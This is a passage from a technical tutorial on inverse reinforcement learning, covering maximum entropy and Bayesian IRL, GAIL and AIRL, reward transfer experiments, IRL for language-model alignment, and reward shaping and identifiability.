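The first pass solves a planning problem, where $\log Z(s)$ is the soft value of state $s$ with an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting. The program must solve this problem again after every change to the reward weights, so the method takes a lot of computation in large environments.

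The hesitant demonstrator illustrates how the gradient works. This example uses discounting, so it requires the causal-entropy version of the method. Starting in A, the demonstrator has feature totals of $(1.9,\ 8.1)$. With all weights at zero, the model goes to each room half the time, and its expected totals are $(5.5,\ 4.5)$. The gradient is $(-3.6,\ 3.6)$, so the first step lowers the reward for A and raises the reward for B. The totals match at the gap of 2.44 calculated above, when the model goes to B 90% of the time from either room. Even then, the model leaves B 10% of the time, which the demonstrator never does. From the same data, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ended with the zero reward.

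### Environments with chance events

The 2008 method needs a correction when actions have random outcomes. Its approximation for this case multiplies $\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$ by the probability of the chance events along the path. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this makes the modelled agent seek risk, because a large enough reward outweighs its low probability. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 2, while a gamble gives 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.1, but its weight is $0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99 \approx 221$, compared with $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for the safe action, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble 97% of the time.

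Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the earlier method's bonus for randomness in the environment. In the example, maximum causal entropy with a weight of 1 predicts that the agent will gamble 13% of the time. Gleave and Toyer also show that the method still amounts to maximising a likelihood, which lets researchers replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The feature-matching argument no longer applies to neural network rewards, though they work well in practice.

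### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403 trips. The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. All trips shared the same weights, and only the destination changed. To save time, the program considered only reasonably good routes.

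| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Both noisy models beat maximum margin planning, which fits a reward that makes the recorded routes better than the alternatives by a margin. The two noisy models differ by less, about one percentage point of shared distance. The difference is clearer in the log probabilities, where the entropy model makes a typical actual route nearly three times as probable as the Boltzmann model does. Route probabilities can also be used to predict destinations: Ziebart and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer, from the first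 part of a trip, which of five destinations the driver was heading for.

These tests measure prediction on the same road network. The fitted reward includes a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, for example, but the experiment doesn't show whether drivers dislike passing from one segment to the next or the penalty makes up for a missing feature.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) applied the same family of methods to the world's roads. The 110 million trips mentioned earlier came from users with navigation switched on. The road network had 200 million states. The researchers divided the world into regions with separate rewards and merged road segments where a driver has no choice to make. Training the final model took 1.4 GPU-years.

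The 16–24% improvement reported in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) is a relative increase in the share of travelled routes that exactly match the suggested route. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The baseline was already strong, since it combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

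Most of the gain over the baseline came from a richer reward. In nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes. With a reward linear in the features, the entropy and Boltzmann models both matched 45.2%. With a neural network plus a separate parameter for every road segment, they matched 50.1% and 49.9%. Maximum margin planning, which treats drivers as taking the best route, matched 46.8% with the same rich reward. So allowing for noise helped, but the choice between the two noise models hardly mattered.

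Barnes and colleagues also built a method between the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models. It plans with the soft equations for the first $H$ steps and assumes the best route after that. Setting $H$ to one gives the Boltzmann model, and leaving it unlimited gives maximum entropy. Ten steps gave the best accuracy, 50.3%, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may weigh many nearby options and approximate the rest of the journey. This is weak evidence about how people plan, because the lead over maximum entropy is only 0.2 percentage points and the researchers used a lenient significance threshold (p below 0.122).

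A useful reward can differ from a preference. In Nottingham, Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour because the map had marked a road as private, based on a gate that is almost never closed. The fitted model put a large positive reward on the gated segment, and the suggested routes improved. The reward corrected an error in the map and did not reflect any special liking for that stretch of road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that even with careful filtering of the data, some learned rewards will not reflect what users want.

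### Bayesian IRL

All the methods so far return a single reward, with no indication of how firmly the demonstrations support it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead compute a probability for every candidate reward. They start with a prior $P(R)$, which expresses what the researcher believes before seeing any behaviour, and combine it with the Boltzmann probability of each recorded action:

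$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{i} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a';R))}.$$

The result is the posterior distribution over rewards. In the two-room world with $\beta = 1$, suppose the gap $R(B) - R(A)$ is 0, 2.44 or 5, with equal prior probability. If 9 of 10 recorded actions lead to B, the posterior probabilities are 2%, 78% and 20%. Reporting only the most probable gap, 2.44, would omit the 20% chance that the gap is 5. If 90 of 100 actions lead to B, the probability of a gap of 5 drops to about one in a million. But this certainty depends on $\beta$, which Ramachandran and Amir treat as known.

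The prior also prevents extreme answers. If all ten recorded actions lead to B, maximum likelihood pushes the gap towards infinity, because a larger gap always makes that record more probable. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior within fixed bounds when the researcher knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior concentrated at the two extremes for tasks with a few goal states. They prove that for a fully known, optimal expert, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. The penalty $\lambda$ from the previous section therefore amounts to a prior belief that rewards are small.

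With many states, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and checks whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, a few rounds of planning are usually enough to update the policy. If the proposed reward is more probable than the current one, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed reward's probability divided by the current one's. After enough steps, the rewards it visits are samples from the posterior.

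"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that its random walk over reward functions needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of states, provided the prior is uniform and the bound on rewards shrinks as the number of states grows. The paper argues that the bound is harmless because one can scale the rewards up afterwards. However, if $\beta$, which sets how reliably the expert is assumed to choose high-value actions, stays fixed, such small rewards describe an expert who acts almost at random, so the guarantee has little relevance to competent experts.

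The experiments tested PolicyWalk on demonstrations from two kinds of imperfect agent, in randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind had stopped learning before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were much closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and led to better policies. Neither kind of agent followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so PolicyWalk worked despite some error in its model of their behaviour.

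### What a posterior is good for

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the policy with the best expected performance over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward, because a policy's value is a linear function of the reward. If the environment is known and the goal is only good average performance, the learner can therefore discard everything except the mean. The full distribution matters when the goal is to avoid bad outcomes, or when the learner can choose which demonstrations to ask for.

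Sampling was too slow to exploit this in large problems. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cut the cost of each step with a method called ValueWalk, which samples optimal action-values instead of rewards. Finding the action-values for a given reward requires solving a planning problem, but going the other way takes one line:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

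*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this idea but replaces the sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior. For any set of states and actions, the network gives the mean action-values, their uncertainty and how they vary together. The training objective favours posteriors that make the expert's actions probable and stay close to the prior.

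They checked the approximation on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The new method's intervals did so in 90.1% of states, compared with 52.1% for a fast method from 2021, which was badly overconfident. The new method was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn to play Atari games from raw pixels. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong imitation method that gives no posterior.

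Using the posterior to make a policy more cautious brought little benefit. Bajgar and colleagues trained a second policy on the same grids to do as well as possible in the worst 10% of cases. On a scale where the optimal policy scores 100, it scored 49.7 in those cases, compared with 49.0 for the ordinary policy. The difference is well within the margin of error. Its average score over the posterior was 90, compared with 106 for the ordinary policy (a policy can exceed 100 here because the scale is based on the true reward).

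The evidence for letting the learner choose its demonstrations is stronger. In a simulated moon-landing task, the learner picked which states the expert should demonstrate from, based on where its uncertainty was greatest or most harmful. It did substantially better than a learner given demonstrations from random states. On the grids, it did nearly as well as a learner using the much slower ValueWalk. The experts on the grids and in the Atari games were simulated agents that followed the Boltzmann model, so the calibration results apply to demonstrators who make mistakes in the way the method assumes.

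## Learning a reward by telling expert and learner apart

Apprenticeship learning and maximum entropy IRL both adjust the reward by comparing the demonstrator with the current learner. The original versions of both rely on hand-designed features and must solve a new planning problem after every change to the reward. Adversarial methods make the same comparison with a neural network, and the learner trains in the environment instead of planning with a known model.

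### A game between a reward and a policy

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the common pattern as a zero-sum game:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{f}\ J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$. The reward player picks the $f$ that puts the expert furthest ahead of the learner, and the policy player then changes $\pi$ to close the gap. If no permitted reward separates the two, the learner does as well as the expert under every permitted reward, including the true one.

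Suppose each room's reward in the two-room world must lie between −1 and 1, and the hesitant demonstrator spends 1.9 discounted steps in A and 8.1 in B. If the learner never leaves A, the reward player does best by choosing −1 for A and 1 for B, which puts the demonstrator 16.2 ahead in total discounted reward. The learner's best reply is to move to B at once. It then spends more time in B than the demonstrator does, so the reward player switches to 1 for A and −1 for B, which puts the demonstrator 1.8 ahead. The learner's best reply is to stay in A, and the cycle starts again. Algorithms avoid this cycle by averaging the policies from all rounds, as Abbeel and Ng's mixture does, or by changing the policy only slightly in each round.

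Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that when the reward can be any function of state and action, maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning returns a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. Together, the two steps find the most random policy that visits every state and takes every action there as often as the expert does. The reward consists of the Lagrange multipliers of this constrained optimization problem, one number per constraint, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the solution.

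Exact matching is impractical with real data, because a large environment has far more states than any set of demonstrations covers, and the learner would have to avoid every state the demonstrations miss. Linear features make the game easy to solve, but a learner can match the expert on a few features while behaving quite differently. Ho and Ermon therefore looked for a reward player that is flexible but tolerates small mismatches.

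### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy produces behaviour, and the second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, which only swaps $D$ and $1-D$.) Each round has four steps:

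1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step to increase $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$, which is high when it classifies both sets correctly.
3. Give each of the learner's recorded actions the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is large where the behaviour looks like the expert's.
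4. Improve the policy on these rewards with a reinforcement learning step that limits how far it can change.

If the discriminator were perfect, its output would depend only on the two occupancy measures:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a) + \rho^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

The score in step 2 would then equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two measures, which is zero only when they are identical. So the policy player is still matching occupancies, but a partial mismatch now adds only a small penalty.

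The table shows the first round in the two-room world. The demonstrator has a 90% chance of choosing the action that leads to B, and the learner acts at random. Both start in A.

| Room and action | Demonstrator's visits | Learner's visits | $D^*$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.19 | 2.75 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| A, move | 1.71 | 2.75 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| B, stay | 7.29 | 2.25 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
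| B, move | 0.81 | 2.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

These rewards encourage the learner to move towards B and stay there. As it improves, its visits become more like the demonstrator's, and the differences between the rewards shrink.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts they had trained on each task's true reward. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Two methods with linear rewards did worse than random on a four-legged "ant". Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm.

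GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. It used about as many steps as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

### Why a perfect discriminator makes a useless reward

Once the learner's occupancies match the demonstrator's, the two columns of visits in the table are the same, and $D^*$ is 0.5 in every row. Every action then earns $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, so an agent trained from scratch on this reward has no reason to prefer B to A. As GAIL gets better at imitation, its final reward therefore contains less information about what the expert wanted.

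The rewards in earlier rounds do favour B, but they depend on the learner as well as the demonstrator. "A, stay" earns little in the first round because the random learner does it too often. Against a learner that never stayed in A, the same action would earn a large reward. The discriminator's output therefore works as a correction to one particular policy. (Other formulas for turning $D$ into a reward behave differently during training, and a later section compares them.)

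### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a usable reward survives at equilibrium. In their method, AIRL, the network doesn't output $D$ directly. It outputs a number $f$, and a fixed formula combines this with the learner's own probability of taking the action:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

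At equilibrium $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires $\exp f(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)$. The learner's policy equals the expert's by then, so

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

The policy's training reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$. This gives the maximum causal entropy objective with $f$ as the reward and an entropy weight of 1. Finn and colleagues had earlier proposed the same idea but classified whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented this version, it failed on all but the simplest of their tasks.

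The logarithm of the expert's policy is a valid reward, but it transfers poorly to other environments. For an expert that follows the maximum causal entropy model, it equals the soft advantage, $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that a high advantage may come from a high immediate reward or from a good next state, and the advantage alone isn't enough to tell which. In the two-room world, $f$ is $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for moving out of A or staying in B, and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$ for the other two actions. If the actions swap effects, as in the earlier example, an agent in A still earns more for "move", which now does nothing, so it never leaves.

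Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ is a shaping term that absorbs the value of future states. Adding $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to a reward never changes the optimal policy (the next section explains why). At equilibrium, under suitable conditions, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant. In the two-room world, this gives $g(B) - g(A) = 2.44$, the same gap as with maximum causal entropy. An agent trained on $g$ alone is rewarded for being in B, so after the swap it learns to choose "stay" in A.

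The split works only because $g$ can't depend on the action. If it could, $g = \log\pi_E$ with $h = 0$ would fit just as well. Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward that leads to the right policy under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state.

### When the reward transfers

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* lists four assumptions the recovery result relies on: the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches the exact equilibrium.

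Fu and colleagues call the connectivity condition decomposability. It requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The two-room world satisfies the condition, because an agent in A can be in A or B one step later.

This condition fails on a chessboard where the agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no square leads to both colours in one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, AIRL could add 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtract 1 from every white one without changing the best policy. If a new version of the board let the agent stand still, this reward might lead it to rest on a black square even when the true reward gives it no reason to. Letting the agent stand still during training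 would have removed the ambiguity.

The requirement of an exact equilibrium may matter even more in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a problem with two states and two actions in which two experts act under different dynamics. Exact knowledge of both experts' policies would determine the reward up to a constant. But both experts are also nearly optimal for a wrong reward, and an agent trained on that reward does badly in a new environment. A reward that fits the experts' behaviour with only a small error can therefore transfer badly.

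### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and four actions, where only one state carried a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could depend on the action recovered a shaped reward.

They then tested transfer on two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point travels through a small maze to a goal, and the wall it must go around moves between training and testing. In the second, a four-legged ant learns to run, and for the test they disable and shrink two of its front legs. They learned a reward in the original environment, then used it to train a new policy in the altered one. For GAIL, they instead transferred the policy directly. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

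| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level method, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The other rewards led the agent back to the old route, which the wall now blocked. The disabled ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as it did when trained on the true reward.

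When *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated these tests, the state-only version scored −8.07 and 175.5, while the state-action version scored −19.3 and 46.1. The ranking was the same as in the original experiment, but the state-action reward did much less badly.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also affects transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran the maze and ant tests with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The best combination used PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train the new policy.

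Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, the unrestricted version of AIRL scored 1,840, about the same as the expert, while the state-only version scored 892. A state-only reward can't, for example, directly penalize effort.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) ran a retraining test on Arctic shipping. New agents trained on a frozen AIRL reward reached goals held out from training in 59% of episodes, compared with 9% for random actions. The state-only form of the reward did best, at 81%. Surprisingly, agents trained on a frozen GAIL discriminator reached 62%, so the discriminator must have stopped well short of the equilibrium at which it carries no information. Retraining on a discriminator has failed badly elsewhere, as a later section describes. Although the AIRL reward was good enough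 to get ships to their destinations, it was a poor account of how captains choose a route. Complete routes planned with it were at least 12 times too long, while those from maximum causal entropy IRL were much more realistic, at 0.77 times the correct length.

### When the learned reward is too weak: poker

*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) tried AIRL on two-player limit Texas hold'em. Players can't see each other's cards and learn the result only at the end of a hand, so an informative reward for each action would help a great deal. The researchers used a public dataset with over a million recorded decisions, but it had a large gap because players who fold never show their cards, so every fold had to be left out.

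New agents trained on the learned reward played against a standard agent trained on the game's real payoffs. Over a million tournaments, the AIRL agent lost 0.693 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Folding every hand would lose about 0.75, so the agent had learned almost nothing useful.

Silue and colleagues then made three changes:

- They added a supervised loss to the policy's objective, which pulls it towards the expert's recorded actions as behaviour cloning does.
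- Where the true rewards of the expert's actions are available, they added a penalty on the squared difference between these and the learned reward.
- They added random noise to the policy's actions, which fades during training, so that the discriminator's task doesn't become too easy or too hard too quickly.

An agent trained on the new reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the same opponent. Professional players consider a margin of 50 meaningful.

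The result shows that AIRL's game can fail to produce a useful reward in a hard environment, and that extra supervision can fix this. The result is weaker evidence about inferring rewards from behaviour alone, because the second change uses the information that IRL is supposed to do without. Silue and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed. They also note that their reward lacks AIRL's theoretical guarantee of transfer.

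### The cost of repeated policy training

Every method in this section trains a policy against a reward that keeps changing, and this training is usually the step that takes the most computation. Ren and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a tree of choices in which the reward is zero everywhere except at one leaf. With two choices per step and 20 steps, there are about a million leaves, and the learner may have to try most of them to find the reward. The reward player can then move the reward to another leaf. GAIL changes its policy only slightly in each round, but it still has to solve a hard exploration problem at least once.

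Much of this search is unnecessary. The learner only has to keep up with the expert, and the expert may be far from optimal under the rewards that come up during the game. Ren and colleagues proved that if the rounds produce rewards $f_1,\dots,f_T$ and policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, and $\bar\pi$ picks one of these policies at random for each run, then under the true reward $r$

$$J(\pi_E,r) - J(\bar\pi,r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_E,f_t) - J(\pi_t,f_t)\big] + \text{(a term that shrinks as } T \text{ grows)}.$$

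The sum measures how far the learner trails the expert, on average, under the rewards it faced. The bound doesn't involve the optimal policies for those rewards, so the learner never has to find them. The last term shrinks because the reward player updates its choices with a standard method, such as gradient steps, that over time does nearly as well as the best fixed reward.

Ren and colleagues keep the search close to the expert by training the policy on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations. The learner sees good states in the demonstrations, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. They call this hybrid IRL, where "hybrid" refers only to the two sources of data, not to evolutionary search.

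The method has two versions, HyPE and HyPER. HyPE estimates action-values from both the demonstrations and the learner's own data. HyPER also learns a model of the environment and practises in it, starting from states the expert visited. An earlier method, FILTER, also started practice from the expert's states, but it had to place the agent in those states in the environment itself, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for a household robot.

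On simulated walking and running tasks with random disturbances, HyPE and HyPER both reached the expert's performance with much less practice than earlier methods. HyPER needed 150,000 steps in the environment, while the methods without a learned model ran for a million. In a harder test, where a simulated ant had to find its way through a large maze, the earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, never reached the goal. HyPE sometimes did, but less often than behaviour cloning. HyPER did better than behaviour cloning. HyPE also did better than cloning when it was reset to the expert's states in the environment itself, but it needed about ten times as much interaction as HyPER to match cloning's performance.

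These gains are in how well the learner imitates the expert. Like Abbeel and Ng's, the proof guarantees a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the true reward. It doesn't guarantee that any of the rewards learned along the way is correct.

### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As an MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a model on example answers, is behaviour cloning because it raises the probability of each token the expert wrote.

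Their IRL version treats the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. It looks for a reward $r$ that makes the expert's answers as probable as possible under the policy that is optimal for $r$:

$$\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_E}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Training starts from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the optimal policy stays close to it. There are too many possible answers to add up their probabilities, so Zeng and colleagues turn the problem into a game much like GAIL's. The reward player raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the model's own. The policy player then trains on the new reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback instead fits a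 reward once, from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the IRL version, the expert's answer always counts as preferred, and the reward changes along with the model.

This may not improve on supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and people write the first one 80% of the time. The best-fitting reward scores the first answer $\beta\ln 4$ higher than the second, and the optimal policy for that reward writes the first answer 80% of the time. Fine-tuning gives the same result directly. More generally, the reward $\beta\log(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes any expert optimal, much as $\log\pi_E$ did in AIRL, so with a flexible reward and unlimited data both methods learn the same policy. Zeng and colleagues argue that IRL generalises better because it models the expert's reward instead of only copying the expert's actions, so the learner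 can still pursue the expert's goals in situations the examples don't cover. They also cite Foster and colleagues' result that exact behaviour cloning needn't get worse on long tasks, and note that nobody seems to have studied how imperfect optimisation changes this. The case for IRL here therefore depends on experiments.

Several recent methods use this kind of game. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a discriminator estimates the probability that a person, not the model, wrote an answer. The model's reward is this probability multiplied by the result of a correctness check, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however human it sounds. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes RARO, which needs no correctness check and trains a single model as both writer and discriminator.

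### A reward with eight features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to a form simple enough for a person to read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of five automatically detected topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and the reward is the logarithm of its output. Training alternates between refitting the discriminator to the model's recent answers and improving the model on the new reward.

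The main experiment used 4,000 example answers, half written for adults and half for children, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B. Another language model judged the trained models' answers against the original model's. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won, leaving out ties.

| Training | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% | 68.4–75.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 75.7–81.9% |
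| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | 70.4–77.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% | 78.9–84.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 83.0–88.2% |

Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers, without a separate reward. Here each pair contained an example answer and one of the model's own.

PARED thus learned something from the examples that fine-tuning had missed. Its lead over direct preference optimisation is less certain because the intervals overlap. Simply maximising the two quality scores made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that learning how the features combine in good answers helped. This didn't hold for a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons and fine-tuning followed by maximising the two scores won 75.9%. With only 500 examples,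 PARED alone beat fine-tuning alone, by 64.6% to 57.9%.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the example answers in this experiment, so the results show that a small model can imitate a larger one. The judge was also a single language model, which Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge may favour certain styles or lengths.

The readable reward was most useful when training went wrong. In one run, the researchers fitted the discriminator once and then froze it. The fitted reward gave longer answers higher scores, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the example answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's. The win rate was 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone. With regular refitting, answers stayed at about 650 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. When the researchers removed length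 from the features, the frozen reward worked almost as well as the refitted one, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6% respectively.

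## Why behaviour does not determine a single reward

In the two-room world, the expert's choices fit $R(B)=1$ and $R(B)=100$ equally well. More recordings of the same expert wouldn't distinguish them, because both rewards predict the same behaviour. When several rewards fit equally well even with unlimited data, the problem is called partial identifiability. The rewards that fit make up the feasible set.

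How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compares the changes to a reward that the data can't reveal with the changes that would alter the final result. The ambiguity does no harm if none of the changes that the data can't reveal would alter that result.

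### Changes that behaviour can't reveal

Let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the state, the action and the next state. Three kinds of change matter most.

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so the scale can't be inferred from an optimal demonstrator. It can be inferred from a noisy demonstrator, but only relative to an assumed noise level.

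Potential-based shaping picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with high potential and a penalty for leaving it. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of this. With a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to each reward.

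Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps each action's expected reward the same. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 10 for one room and 0 for the other gives the same expected reward as 5 for each. The agent chooses only the action, so it behaves the same way under both schemes. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value without changing the expected reward.

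### Why shaping preserves optimal policies

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They were interested in giving learners helpful hints along the way (a later section covers programs that learn such hints). The proof adds up the shaped rewards along a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[R_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_t \;+\; \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

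The term added for entering each state cancels the term subtracted for leaving it one step later, so only the first and last potentials remain. With finitely many states the potentials are bounded, so $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The return of every run therefore changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies from any given state stays the same.

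The same argument applies to noisy demonstrators. Shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by $\Phi(s)$, and Boltzmann action probabilities depend only on the differences between those values, so shaping leaves them unchanged. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator also maximises the entropy of its policy, which shaping doesn't affect.

Let $R(A)=0$ and $R(B)=1$ in the two-room world, and choose the potentials $\Phi(A)=10$ and $\Phi(B)=0$. Staying in A now earns $0 + 0.9\times 10 - 10 = -1$. The other entries follow in the same way:

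| Action | Next room | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 0 | −1 |
| A, move | B | 0 | −10 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 1 |
| B, move | A | 1 | 10 |

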